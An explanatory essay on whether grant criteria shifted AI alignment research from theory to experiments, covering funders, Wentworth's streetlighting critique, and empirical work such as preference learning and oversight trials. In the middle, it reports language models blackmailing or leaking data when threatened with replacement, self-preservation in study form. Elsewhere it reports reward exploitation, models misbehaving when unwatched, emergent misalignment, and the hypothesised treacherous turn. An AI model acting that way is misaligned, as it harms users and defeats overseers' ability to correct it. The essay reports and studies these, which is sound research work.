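# Did grant criteria move AI alignment research from theory to experiments?

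## Theory, experiments and the people who paid for them

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Between 2017 and 2025, its main focus moved from mathematics and conceptual argument to experiments on trained models. Some researchers blame funders, who they believe favoured projects with measurable results.

John Wentworth makes the best-known version of the charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, who works on theory himself, imagines two newcomers with a few months of support. Alice takes on a hard problem, sees that she is getting nowhere and gives it up. Bob takes an easier one and ends with "toy but tangible outputs", so he carries on and "funders keep funding him". Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive. Wentworth argues that when this happens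 across a field, most people in it end up working on easy problems.

He blames funders in part, but he mainly blames recruitment through the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. His distinction between hard and easy problems is also different from the one between theory and experiment, since he says outright that theorists are not the only people who make headway.

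### The problem and two ways of working on it

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. A network can score well for reasons its makers never intended. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says alignment aims for systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It considers current methods probably insufficient for future systems.

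Alice's problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, shows why the difficulty may grow as systems become more capable. A system that can tamper with its supervisors' sensors could hide a failure completely, and training cannot correct an error that nobody detects. For most of this period, researchers worried mainly about systems that did not exist yet. They could reason about such systems in the abstract, or experiment on weaker ones and hope the lessons carried over.

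Theoretical work is alignment research whose main product is a definition, a proof, a model or an argument. It includes conceptual work, which researchers argue in prose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a theoretical project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They use mechanism and information design, the economics of rules, incentives and information. One part of the project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs result. Another part concerns memory. A developer can decide what an AI system retains, which may offer a means of control that has no counterpart among humans.

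The dispute centres on a more abstract kind of theory called agent foundations, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It studies what idealized reasoning is and what goal-directed agents are. One of its questions is under what conditions an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its original goals.

Empirical work mainly produces results from experiments on trained AI systems. One example is *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, which the research consultancy Arb Research included in its survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Lynch and colleagues gave 16 language models free access to a fictional company's email and confronted them with threats such as being replaced. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. Another laboratory can repeat the experiment with a new model and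 compare the figures.

A good deal of research fits neither definition cleanly:

- Timaeus, a research group, applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to real networks. Its researchers look for the moments in training when a network's internal structure changes abruptly.
- The research group Simplex studies the geometry of the patterns inside trained models and asks whether some simple mathematical structure underlies them.
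- The Alignment Research Center works on "heuristic explanations", formal arguments about what a given network will do. Its target is a method that predicts properties of the network's outputs at least as accurately as running the network on many sample inputs would. The work is mathematics, but it has a numerical standard to beat.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Their grant pays for tests of whether that property makes large models easier to predict and steer.

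Arb Research classifies Timaeus and Simplex as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and the Alignment Research Center as theory. Someone else could reasonably do the opposite, so any count of the money that went to theory depends on how these groups are classified. The British institute treated the difference as a matter of degree. In its call for proposals, reproduced in ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, it ordered the research priorities "from most theoretical to most empirical", starting with information theory and cryptography.

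Theory was the smaller side by 2025, wherever one draws the line between theory and experiment. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, counted as full-time staff, work on adjusting models' outputs through training, mostly inside AI companies, and that 50 to 100 work on sparse coding, one interpretability technique. It estimates ten people or fewer for most of the theoretical agendas whose size it gives. The estimates are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. The reviewers also say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on. This bias probably makes the survey undercount theorists, but hardly by enough to hide a theoretical majority.

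### Who paid

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of alignment research. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It has funded AI safety work since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It finds most grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so the judgement of a few staff members carries great weight. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, puts its AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, more than ten times those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that money went to policy and other non-technical work. The team that funds technical research made more than $150 million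 in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS notice for a fellowship with the team.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. SFF convenes a panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, for each grant round. Each Recommender estimates how much good each applicant would do with more money, and Tallinn specifies how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. Software turns these judgements into proposed grants, which Tallinn can adjust. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, and SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists MIRI and Wentworth among the recipients.

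The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a smaller scale and often paid individuals. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so the two were not fully independent. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the wealth of a cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022, gave tens of millions of dollars to AI safety within months, and ended when the exchange went bankrupt in November.

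Governments began funding alignment research later. The US National Science Foundation started a programme on safe AI systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Britain's main effort is the Alignment Project, which funds the work of Bergemann and Morris and of Silverstein and Ganguli. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the initial fund at more than £15 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft also back it.

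AI companies support alignment research mainly by employing the people who do it, and grant databases don't record their salaries. The companies also make some grants. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that a later group of 11 grantees shared more than $5 million, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents.

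### An outline of dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, a language model that can attempt many tasks from a few written examples |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| February 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens |
| November 2022 | FTX goes bankrupt and the Future Fund ends |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
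| July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment, a large in-house alignment team |
| 2024 | MIRI turns from technical research to communications and policy |
| July 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute launches the Alignment Project |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |

### Three claims in one charge

The argument that funders' demand for measurable results pushed theory aside consists of three claims: that funding shifted from theory to experiments, that funders required measurable results, and that this requirement caused the shift in research. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the others.

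Funding for theory can be measured as a share of all alignment funding or as a dollar amount, and the two can move in opposite directions. If theorists received $5 million out of $10 million in one year and $10 million out of $100 million some years later, their share would fall from 50% to 10% while the amount they received doubled. A theorist who lost a grant and a funder who points to a growing budget for theory could therefore both be telling the truth. Both measures are harder to calculate when funders give general support, which is money for an organization that isn't tied to a project. SFF describes almost all its 2025 grants that way, so it is impossible to tell from the label on such a grant whether the money paid for theory or experiments.

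Published calls for proposals and grantmakers' stated reasons for particular decisions are evidence of whether funders' criteria, written or unwritten, required measurable results. Statements of general philosophy are weaker evidence. Coefficient Giving, for example, writes that where its ultimate goals are very hard to measure, as with the risk of a global catastrophe, it relies on "strategic prioritization of intermediate goals" and on qualitative comparison. Under this approach, grantees don't have to prove that they have made the world safer, but programme officers may still prefer intermediate goals that can be quantified.

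The hardest claim to establish is that grant criteria caused the shift. Funders might have moved first, with researchers following the money. Or researchers might have changed their interests first, so that funders received and funded more proposals for experiments. The order of events is therefore relevant, as is what happened to theory under funders with other rules. A count of rejected proposals would not settle the question, because researchers who expect a refusal may change their subject before they apply, so a requirement could change the field without producing any rejections. Wentworth's explanation could hold even without a written requirement, if grantmakers renewed funding for people who had something to show for their work.

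### Why a funder might say no

A mathematician might ask for two years' salary to work out when a self-modifying agent keeps its goals, and the funder might decline. The funder could have any of at least three motives for declining, and the rejection letter would be the same for each.

A funder may have a measurability requirement, which means a project must promise results an outsider can check, such as experiments, benchmarks or milestones. A mathematician can promise only to think about a problem, and may have nothing to show after two years.

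A funder may instead apply a relevance criterion, requiring the project to bear on the kind of AI the funder expects, which in recent years has usually meant large neural networks. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects on these grounds to the "heuristic arguments" of Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. It argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical" and that progress in alignment will probably come the same way. This objection does not depend on whether the work can be measured. The centre's later target, to match or beat sampling, is about as checkable as a goal in theoretical research can be, but such a sceptic could accept this and still expect the mathematics to be useless.

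Grantmakers may also be unable to tell good work from bad. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), a farewell from the LTFF's lead, says that grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of an area without many years of experience in it, which makes it hard to back promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. The LTFF tried to address this by using part-time evaluators who spent most of their week doing research or running organizations. A grantmaker who cannot follow a proof can still count papers, so limited expertise can also lead to a measurability requirement in practice.

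The three motives call for different remedies. A funder can drop a rule about milestones or hire a specialist, but a relevance criterion rests on a forecast about AI, and funders will change it only if an argument about AI persuades them. The British institute at least separated some of these considerations on paper. It screened more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability.

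A funder's refusal to support agent foundations is poor evidence of its motive, because that work offers few quick checks, isn't closely tied to neural networks and is hard for outsiders to judge. Decisions about less typical applicants are more informative. A theorist who studies how neural networks learn but can't promise milestones should pass a relevance criterion and fail a measurability requirement. Someone who proposes a benchmark for simple agents in a toy grid world should fail the relevance criterion and pass the measurability requirement. A funder that lacks only expertise might support either applicant once a specialist it trusts had vouched for the work.

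## The case that grant criteria drove the shift

People who blame funders for the decline of theory argue that a grantmaker who must choose among applicants she doesn't know will favour those whose results she can check, and that a few years of such choices can change what a young field works on. They seldom accuse funders of disliking theory. Wentworth explains how this shift could happen without anyone intending it. Other critics name a particular funder.

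### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024, Wentworth posted *The Field of AI Alignment* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this argument takes place. The post opens with an old joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is searching here because "this is where the light is". Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers do the same, working on problems where they can make progress rather than on those that may decide whether humanity survives. He had hoped for years that alignment would mature into a field with agreed problems and methods, but by then he considered that hope "basically dead".

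He assumes that the field is streetlighting and tries to explain how it happened. Rather than prove the assumption, he links to older criticisms of particular research plans and remarks that a full defence would run to hundreds of pages that nobody will ever write. A reader who thinks most current research is sound will find little in the essay to change her mind.

The explanation begins with selection, which Wentworth illustrates with a story about two researchers, Alice and Bob. Bob works on an easier problem, debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Alice gets nowhere with eliciting latent knowledge and moves into technical governance. Wentworth writes that she might instead go on until she burns out, or funders might "correctly see that she has no outputs and stop funding her". The funders would be right that Alice has produced nothing,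 and the harm comes from applying the same accurate test to everyone repeatedly.

Some invented figures show how quickly this could work. Suppose 100 newcomers take hard problems, 100 take easy ones, and funders renew only the people with results. If 90% of those on easy problems and 30% of those on hard ones have results each time a grant runs out, then after two renewals 81 people are left on easy problems and nine on hard ones. The split has gone from even to nine to one, though no researcher has changed her mind and no funder has any opinion about theory. But the same split would occur without funders if 70% of the people on hard problems and 10% of those on easy ones got discouraged and quit at each stage.

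Most of the essay concerns the second kind of pressure, which would exist whoever was paying. A third newcomer, Carol, gives up on the problem of sensor tampering before she could lose a grant over it. She wonders for a few seconds how anyone could manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start and returns to something easier. Afterwards she may tell herself that working on the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. More often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth also describes the head of an AI company who consults two safety thinkers and adopts the view that leaves more room for racing ahead. The influence of the student clubs he mainly blames doesn't depend on funders either, since he believes their recruits lack the technical background to see how to start on the hard problems.

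Grants appear only once in Wentworth's story, when Bob gets his and Alice doesn't get hers. His remedies don't involve funders either. He wants the field to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, and he wants them to form their own community with its own meetings. In a separate exchange about public money, he wrote that the incentives from existing funding are, "for all their flaws", far better than those government funding would bring. He also concedes that his selection model is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. The essay therefore gives the case against funders only a mechanism by which they could have displaced theory.

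### The complaint against Open Philanthropy

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* (2025), by the LessWrong writer plex, makes the accusation more directly. For several years plex kept a public list of AI safety funders, and has helped raise about $2 million for organizations in the field. About a year before writing the review, plex looked briefly through some five years of Open Philanthropy's grants. In plex's opinion, the grants were much better before Holden Karnofsky, who had led the organization, left.

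In the review, plex calls Open Philanthropy "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and too reluctant to back odd projects that might matter a great deal. Plex thinks it puts too much funding into tests of AI models, interpretability, and academics whose methods could never work on a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. As the main remedy, plex proposes funding "actual alignment work" and hiring some of the rare people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit. Plex still concludes that Open Philanthropy probably does more good than harm, a mild verdict by the forum's standards.

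The signals plex means include credentials, which describe a person, whereas a measurability requirement applies to a project. An eminent professor with a vague theoretical proposal would have excellent credentials but fail a measurability requirement. This part of the complaint therefore fits a funder that lacks expertise better than one that insists on experiments, as does the remedy of hiring better judges.

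The complaint is also about a particular kind of theory. In a review of the British Alignment Project, plex writes that most of the project's research priorities avoid the hard part of alignment, and recommends adding agent foundations. Judging by those priorities, plex would not see the programme as good news for theory, even though it would add to a count of theoretical grants. But plex allows that the programme may turn out to be one of the best funders around.

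Another critic on LessWrong connects the neglect of theory to the ease of judging experiments. On this account, Open Philanthropy is betting that AI systems will eventually do much of the alignment research themselves, so it pays for methods that keep moderately capable systems in line. It can fund academics to make progress on those methods even if they don't understand the deeper problem, and can assess that progress "with relative ease due to nice feedback loops". The critic objects that somebody must first work out what to ask the AI, which takes mathematics and philosophy, and that Open Philanthropy underinvests in both. Because Open Philanthropy is so large, other donors may assume that it has technical research covered. People who would rather do theory take the jobs that exist, and the critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out doing work they believed would not matter.

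That is the most complete version of the argument, but it also contains another explanation for the shift. If Open Philanthropy really expects AI systems to do the later research, it has a strategic reason to pay for experiments on current models, even if theory were just as easy to assess. plex mentions another possible motive. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of the money Open Philanthropy distributes, has ruled out some areas, and plex's examples include building up the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong in which agent foundations developed. A theorist who lost support for that reason would have lost it even if her work had been easy to assess.

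*Criticism Thread*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the concentration of power at Open Philanthropy. It argues that alignment is so hard to judge that grantmakers end up trusting people who are close to them, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also says that a single grantmaker can block a grant even when a respected researcher thinks highly of the applicant's work, and that the refusal may drive the applicant out of alignment. The post recommends regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to many people and lets each decide alone, so that applicants have less reason to cater to the tastes of a few grantmakers. One commenter attributes the closeness instead to people who care about AI safety moving to Berkeley to be near one another, and suspects that the new regranters would be the people who already receive grants.

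If this criticism is right, it partly undercuts the idea that grantmakers required measurable results. A grantmaker who knows a theorist well can rely on trust instead of checkable results and support her through two years with nothing to show. Such favouritism should have protected theorists inside the Berkeley circle, where MIRI was based, and hurt those outside it.

### From a cheap check to a changed field

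The argument starts with a shortage of people to judge alignment research. One commenter counted two technical AI safety grantmakers on Open Philanthropy's website. A funder with so few grantmakers has little time for each proposal. Unlike an investor, it also can't find out whether it chose well in time to adjust its grants, because, as plex points out, the true test of alignment funding is whether advanced AI turns out well for humanity. The best substitute for that test is the opinion of people who understand the problem deeply, but they are few and busy.

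A paper or a benchmark score is much easier to check. Asking an expert instead may not help funders much. Wentworth has suggested that once a field contains a lot of weak research, an outsider who defers to a randomly chosen expert will usually get bad advice. He was writing about academic fields in general, but his point suggests a feedback loop. Funders who rely on easy checks would pay for more research that passes them, and the next funder to seek advice would meet more experts who built their reputations on such research.

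The effect should be strongest on newcomers, because they depend on a series of short grants. A junior researcher who commented on Wentworth's essay described a "paper grind" that most beginners keep up for too long. This person had quit, and would have quit sooner without short-term grants for which visible progress was important. Another commenter had tried the hard version of the problem several times, alone and unfunded, had burned out each time, and felt that funders had failed people like them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, imagined someone finishing MATS, a programme that trains new researchers under mentors, and already wondering which fashionable experimental topic to put in an application to the Long-Term Future Fund. A defender of MATS disagreed with him about the programme's value but accepted this point, replying that scholars should not have to write highly competitive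 applications so early and that some should get one or two years of unconditional money.

Applicants can also adjust to grant criteria before anyone judges their proposals. One participant in the discussion recalled that five years earlier people said almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat, and that they would look for money for something "vaguely related to AI and safety". Another commenter guessed that if Open Philanthropy had announced a very large fund for alignment, many existing teams would have explained why their research already qualified. Even an application form can have this effect. A fellowship for doctoral students asked for a technical specification of the proposed research, and one critic protested that the aim was to fund ideas that nobody could yet specify.

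All this is testimony, most of it from people who wanted money for theory or sympathized with those who did. It shows that some researchers felt the pressure, but not how many gave in or how many would have turned to experiments anyway. The only participant who tried to assess the alternative, a former grantee, argued that grantmakers had already paid for a good deal of early-career exploration and relatively little had come of it, so a higher bar seemed right. Benson-Tilsen argued that nobody had tried this kind of funding properly, which would require commitments of two years or more, with experienced alignment researchers judging how a person's thinking developed and valuing a good criticism as much as a new proposal.

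### What empirical researchers answer

Many of those who objected to Wentworth's essay denied that they had drifted into experiments by default. One commenter still backed both eliciting latent knowledge and debate because, in their opinion, the theoretical objections didn't rule out every messy, partial solution. They said they would give up on both approaches if the objections did, but thought people too often stop at the first difficulty. Another commenter knew researchers at the Alignment Research Center and at two empirical groups, Redwood Research and METR. They thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the main problem. They added that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to persuade those researchers that their plans were doomed, and that he almost certainly couldn't.

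Wentworth's answer is that a person who flinches from a hard problem will always find some rationalization, and will find another if somebody argues her out of it. This may describe some people, but it gives him no way to tell a rationalization from a good reason, since a researcher with a good reason would look exactly like Carol from the outside. The selection model avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on a theory of what researchers are thinking.

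Leo Gao replied with an example from the history of AI. Specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of understanding, and that making them larger was no progress on the real problem. That view became harder and harder to defend, so Gao's point was that progress on a hard problem need not look like a direct attack on it. Wentworth agreed to some extent, and accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he said that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, and the paper on how language models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it appeared.

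The two of them nearly agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said that the field would plausibly be on track to deal with the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects. This is a large concession, because plex thinks Open Philanthropy spends too much on interpretability, among other areas. Even the critics, then, do not agree about which experiments a better funder would have refused.

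Thomas Kwa objected that theorists can't agree on what the hard problems are. The lists that Wentworth cites all differ, and Paul Christiano once published 27 points of disagreement with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Somebody who refuses to leave a hard problem may therefore spend years on the wrong one, and Kwa guesses that this has been as big a problem as streetlighting. On his view, a funder who stops paying Alice may be helping the field. Reviewing *The Field of AI Alignment* a year later, he stood by his view that much of what Wentworth condemns is "correct prioritization by tractability", though he granted that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

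Others argued that researchers themselves need checks, because a long chain of abstract reasoning can go wrong at an early step without anyone noticing, whereas an experiment can reveal the mistake. Someone who expects powerful AI within about five years has a further reason to work on existing systems, because companies would not adopt a wholly new approach in time. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model, but even he found the blanket dismissals silly. He called research on debate, Bob's subject, vitally important.

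Most of these replies are about whether the field went wrong, but funders could have moved it whether or not it did. Still, if researchers chose experiments for reasons they can defend, they would have chosen them under a patient funder too, and grant criteria would have made little difference to them. On the other hand, one commenter reported that only about 20% of participants in the last four or so MATS programmes were undergraduates, and that student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. If this means Wentworth has overrated the student clubs, then what happens to people after they enter the field, including the grants they receive, must explain more of the shift.

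### What should follow if the critics are right

If grant criteria drove the shift, theory should have shrunk most where funders demanded checkable results, and it should recover where they don't. The rival explanations give no reason to expect this. If the arrival of language models caused the shift, theory should have shrunk under strict and lenient funders alike, because researchers could use the models whoever funded them. If theorists had stopped believing in their own work, a lenient funder would not bring them back to it. And if companies drew researchers away with much higher salaries, they could do so as easily from lenient funders as from strict ones.

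If the critics are right, people on six-month grants should also have given up theory sooner than tenured professors. Theorists with a target that outsiders can check, such as those at the Alignment Research Center, should have kept their funding more easily than those in agent foundations. However, a relevance criterion would also favour the centre, because it studies neural networks. Wentworth's low opinion of government money suggests that public funders should be especially reluctant to fund work like his, so the British programme is a useful test.

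A funder that didn't require results within months could end up paying for a lot of theory without increasing the total amount being done, because theorists refused by other funders would apply to it. A recovery in theory would support the critics only if it included people who took up theory, or returned to it, because their funding no longer depended on quick results.

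## The case that language models made experiments worth doing

Experiments may have taken over alignment research because they became far more informative, regardless of what funders wanted. In 2017, a researcher who wanted to test an idea on a trained system mostly had to work with simple video games, simulated robots and small agents on a grid. None of these could answer a question or mislead the person asking it. By 2021, a researcher with a paid account could ask GPT-3 about medicine or law and see it repeat superstitions. On this view, researchers turned to experiments because something like the systems they had been theorizing about now existed.

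### Grids, games and backflips

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, turned eight safety problems into small puzzles for a learning agent. The agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten squares and collects a reward. A second score, which the agent never sees, measures how well it does what the designers actually want. The "absent supervisor" puzzle tests whether the agent behaves well only while someone is watching. A random draw decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent loses points for stepping on a certain tile only when the supervisor is there. The designers want it to behave the same way in both cases.

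Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues had expected this, since neither algorithm could optimize a score it had no access to. A theorist could have worked out the result without running the experiment. The puzzles made the problems precise and gave other researchers a benchmark, but they could reveal little that their designers hadn't built in. The team also left out two problems, learning what people want and supervising tasks that are hard to check, because these were harder to express on a grid.

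Researchers had already begun other experiments on the first of those problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and choose the better one. A neural network then learned a reward that explained their choices. If the network gives the two clips total rewards of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). This probability is 50% when the totals are equal and about 88% when the first clip leads by two points. A second network learned to earn the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to specify in code. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues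 (2018) added human demonstrations, tried the method on nine games, and found some cases in which the agent exploited flaws in the learned reward.

Experimental alignment research therefore began before language models. But anyone can judge a backflip, and theorists worried most about systems whose supervisors could not tell good behavior from bad.

### What language models made testable

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to GPT-2. The team, at OpenAI, showed people four continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and trained the model to produce more like it. To keep the model from drifting into gibberish that happened to score well, they trained it on r − β log(π/ρ) instead of the predicted reward r. Here π and ρ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the original model give to the text,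 and β controls how heavily the tuned model is penalized for departing from the original. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

The method worked less well on summaries. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. This failure, which arose in training without anyone designing it, was a mild case of a system learning to satisfy its supervisors instead of doing the task. AI companies later used variants of the method to train ChatGPT and other chatbots to do what users ask.

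Language models also gave researchers a way to study honesty. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time, while a person with internet access did so 94% of the time. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they are better at imitating text from the web, including its superstitions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3 by discarding draft questions that it consistently got right. Other researchers have since used the questions to check whether new kinds of training make a model less honest.

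The other problem missing from the grids, supervising tasks that are hard to check, also became testable. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, observed that GPT-3 seemed to know enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to write like one of them. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. The first group has to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

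A team led from Anthropic ran the first trial, using existing exam questions in place of the experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports that participants answered 57% of the questions correctly on their own, the model alone got 66% at best, and participants who could chat with the model got 75%. The trial was easier than the situation it stood for, because participants saw the right answer after each question, and the team excluded two of the ten participants for doing too well unaided. Participants sometimes trusted the model too much. When their pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Research on oversight has continued, and Arb Research lists new rules for debates between AI systems and a trial of whether such debates help people assess controversial claims.

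More capable models then failed in ways that surprised the people testing them. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give violent advice and assert that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching.

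The 20% figure probably overstates the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on a longer list of questions fixed in advance. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance can also cause it.

### Experiments without a laboratory

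When Cotra wrote her post, she thought this kind of research had only just become possible, and "mostly only in industry AI labs". Researchers outside those labs soon had more access. Two of the three people behind TruthfulQA worked at Oxford, and the team used GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. Betley and colleagues listed no AI company affiliations. They came mostly from nonprofits and universities, and one worked at the UK AI Security Institute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) retrained two GPT models through OpenAI's service and two large Chinese models through another service, Tinker.

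Schreiber and Goldstein, both at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested GPT-4o and 12 models whose parameters, or internal numbers, are public. The largest had 671 billion parameters. They evaluated more than a million responses, and for their main test they used another AI model to do the marking, which Lin and colleagues had done by hand. They could examine the public models at successive points in training, but OpenAI's service did not allow this for GPT-4o.

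Low cost alone cannot explain the move to experiments, because anyone could download DeepMind's grid puzzles for free in 2017. Language models made the difference by letting people outside the AI companies experiment on systems close to the most capable in existence.

### Whether the results carry over

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought these changes let researchers do real experiments, where five years earlier they had been limited to thought experiments. In 2023 he complained that many of the field's roughly 300 researchers were doing "blue-sky theory" with little connection to real models. He also criticized Christiano's heuristic arguments, and expected alignment to advance through experiments, as deep learning had.

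He criticized the experimenters almost as strongly. He wrote that most of the others in the field were doing work only vaguely related to the problem or refining methods that would predictably fail on systems beyond human ability. He wanted researchers to reason about which methods might still work on such systems, then test those methods on current systems. He liked, for example, a technique for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements of its answers.

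His appeal to the history of deep learning has a weakness. People trying to make models more capable can usually tell from a score when a change has failed. In alignment, the most feared failure would not show up in the score. A system might behave well throughout training because it has worked out that its makers would correct anything else, then turn on them once it is powerful enough. Researchers call this the treacherous turn, and theorists doubt that anyone could foresee it by testing weaker systems.

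Cotra raised the objection to her own proposal and admitted she had no complete answer. She expected smaller treacheries to appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. She added that only some conceptual research aimed at the problem, and that nobody knew whether it would succeed. Yudkowsky, who commented on a draft, was more positive about her proposal than she had expected. He thought tools for inspecting a model's reasoning might give a few warnings, but would stop doing so once a model could hide its reasoning from them.

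The most common kind of empirical work, adjusting a model's outputs through training, also rests on many assumptions about future systems. Arb Research lists some, including that models will learn roughly human concepts and will find it hard to deceive anyone on their first attempt. An experiment can support these assumptions for a current model, but a theorist can still doubt that they will hold for its successors.

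Experiments have shown that results from one model can carry over poorly to a larger one. Betley and colleagues found that the effect of insecure code was almost absent in weaker models but appeared in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 public models, with two training runs for each. Only two models showed the effect in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who had tested only small models could easily have concluded there was no problem.

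That supports the theorists' doubts, although experiments on larger models exposed the mistake. Further experiments can also correct researchers' views about a proposed remedy. Betley and colleagues studied one 32-billion-parameter model and doubted that stopping the training early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it helped in five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task. Researchers can keep learning this way as long as each new kind of failure becomes visible before it becomes dangerous. Cotra thought that likely enough to make the work worthwhile, but Yudkowsky was much less hopeful.

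### Why theory did not grow as well

Better experiments explain why empirical work grew, but not why theory didn't grow too. New experimenters would shrink theory's share of the field even if every theorist kept working. But if the number of theorists fell, or stayed flat while funding multiplied, then people or money must have been scarce, or something else must have limited theory.

Suitable researchers may well have been scarce. Cotra thought it very hard to make progress in conceptual research without a particular kind of inspiration, whereas a strong software engineer could retrain for experiments on large models in six to 12 months. If she was right, even a very patient funder would have found many new experimenters and few new theorists. People who could do both had to choose how to divide their time. Christiano, one of the best-known theorists, led a 2020 project that trained language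 models to summarize Reddit posts, and this left him less time for theory.

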